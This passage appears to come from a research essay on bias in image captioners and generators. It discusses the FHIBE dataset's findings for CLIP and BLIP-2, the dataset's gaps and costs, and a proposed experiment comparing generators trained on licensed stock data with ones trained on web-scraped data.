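FHIBE tests models that interpret images, including the captioners and encoders that developers use to build image generators. It can't test the images that Firefly or Getty's generator produce. Xiang and colleagues used it to test CLIP and BLIP-2, the model that wrote CommonCanvas's captions. CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", and it disproportionately associated people of African or Asian ancestry with rural settings. When the researchers asked BLIP-2 why someone was likeable, it often answered "because she is a woman". When they asked neutral questions about people's occupations, it sometimes answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief", and these answers varied with the person's pronouns and ancestry.

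These results make it more plausible that machine-written captions bring web stereotypes into a licensed archive. They don't show how often BLIP-2's captions do this, because describing a picture is a different task from answering leading questions about it.

The detailed labels also help explain why tests disagree. Models that detect people were more accurate for people with darker skin in FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin in FACET, a scraped test set. Xiang and colleagues traced the disagreement to features such as pose and how much of the body was visible. For one detector, skin tone made no significant difference in FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body. A tester who used only one of the datasets could have reported a racial bias in either direction, depending on the dataset.

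Collecting images with consent also creates gaps in a dataset. Every FHIBE participant was an adult who had passed a short English test, and every picture had to show the person's head, so the dataset can't test how a model handles children, or the hands and silhouettes common in stock photography. The people in its images also tend to stand near the camera, in the centre of the frame.

Xiang and colleagues measured this sameness with the Vendi score, which rises as the pictures in a set become more varied. FHIBE scored 70, compared with 86 to 151 for three scraped datasets and 29 and 42 for two other consent-based ones. With the people masked out so that only the scene counted, FHIBE scored 31 and the scraped datasets scored 54 to 74. Models did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets for many tasks, probably in part because its pictures are simpler. Masking would also be a good way to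 test whether a generator produces a narrow range of scenes, since an output correction that varies the people might leave the backgrounds unchanged.

FHIBE is also small. Dividing its images by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together leaves a median of nine pictures per group. Zero errors on nine pictures is compatible with an error rate of up to 28%, or more if several of them show the same person.

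The team paid an average of $10.75 for each of 28,703 pictures and kept just over a third of them. At that price, a training set as large as Getty's would cost about $5 billion, so this standard of consent is much more realistic for testing than for training.

### The comparison that would settle the question

Comparing commercial generators can't isolate the effect of licensing. Hammad and Sowah couldn't tell whether the differences they found came from training data or from architecture, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed enough about either. Different testers got conflicting results even from a single company's generator, Firefly.

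Gokaslan and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison. Their Flickr model and their recaptioned LAION model shared a design and a captioner, so they differed mainly in the source of their pictures, but the team measured only image quality. If the LAION model still exists, someone could cheaply count the people in both models' output. However, this would compare the web with Flickr photographs, which aren't stock photographs.

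To test licensing itself, a team would need an agency's cooperation. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Draw 10 million pictures at random from a stock archive and 10 million from a web scrape, and remove duplicates in the same way.
2. Have one captioning model describe all of them.
3. Train generators of the same design and size on each set, at least twice per set with different random starting points.
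4. Give every generator the same neutral requests, with the same settings and no output correction.
5. Add the same correction to all the generators and repeat the requests.
6. Have coders who don't know which generator made each picture record what it shows.

Ten million pictures per set is probably enough. Gokaslan and colleagues found that quality scores were about the same whether they trained on 10 million LAION pictures or 1.1 billion. Models could still learn rare features less well, but something that appeared in 0.01% of the archive would have about 1,000 examples in each set.

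Measuring the effect of the captions requires a second experiment. Using one captioner isolates the effect of the pictures, but it discards the photographers' keywords and the scraped alt text, which may carry their own norms. Training another pair of generators with the original text would show how much that text adds.

The text encoder is harder to neutralise. *Opt-In Art* (2024) offers a partial precedent. It used BERT, an encoder trained only on text, because the generator was meant to be trained on photographs and no art. A team studying licensing could also use BERT to keep out associations learned from web pictures. BERT would still add any associations it had learned from text about nurses and engineers, but these would be the same for both generators.

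The image generation settings also have to match. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) is about how a model's bias changes with these settings. Repeating the training also matters, because two models trained on the same pictures can differ by chance. If two archive-trained generators differ from each other as much as they differ from the scrape-trained ones, the archive hasn't had a detectable effect.

Coders should record gender, age, skin colour and visible disability, and also what each person is doing, who is with them, where they are and how they seem to feel. The number of pictures depends on the size of the difference the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, a rough formula is:

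pictures per generator ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the two shares and p is their average. Distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 400 pictures from each generator, while distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,400, so most of the coding work would go to the rarest features.

Running the same requests with and without a correction separates what the generator has learned from what users see, and can also reveal side effects. When Luo and colleagues asked a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL for "a tennis player", 51% of the players were women. Adding "South Asian" to the request reduced that share to 22%. A correction that varied only ethnicity could therefore make the gender balance worse, and a tester who counted only ethnicity would miss the change.

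If the archive-trained generators produced more smiling people in emptier rooms than the scrape-trained ones in every training run, that would be strong evidence that the archive caused the difference. If both produced the same scenes, critics of licensed data would need another explanation for them. Neither result would show whether training on pictures affects the advice a model gives, because these generators only produce images.

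### What outsiders can check today

Public training summaries provide very little of what this experiment needs. They list the kinds of source a developer used, but they don't give the number of pictures that show older people, offices or hospital beds, and nobody can use them to draw a random sample of the pictures. They also don't cover output corrections, because they describe only training content.

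An agency could fill much of this gap without releasing any pictures. It could draw 3,000 at random from the archive it licenses for training, have independent coders record the features listed above, and publish the counts. If a feature appeared in none of the 3,000, its rate in the archive would very probably be below 0.1%, provided that few of the pictures came from the same shoots. Researchers could code 3,000 pictures from a public scrape in the same way to test directly whether the archive differs from the web. Developers could also let auditors switch off the output correction, so that a count of the people in Firefly's pictures would no longer depend on the tester's location.
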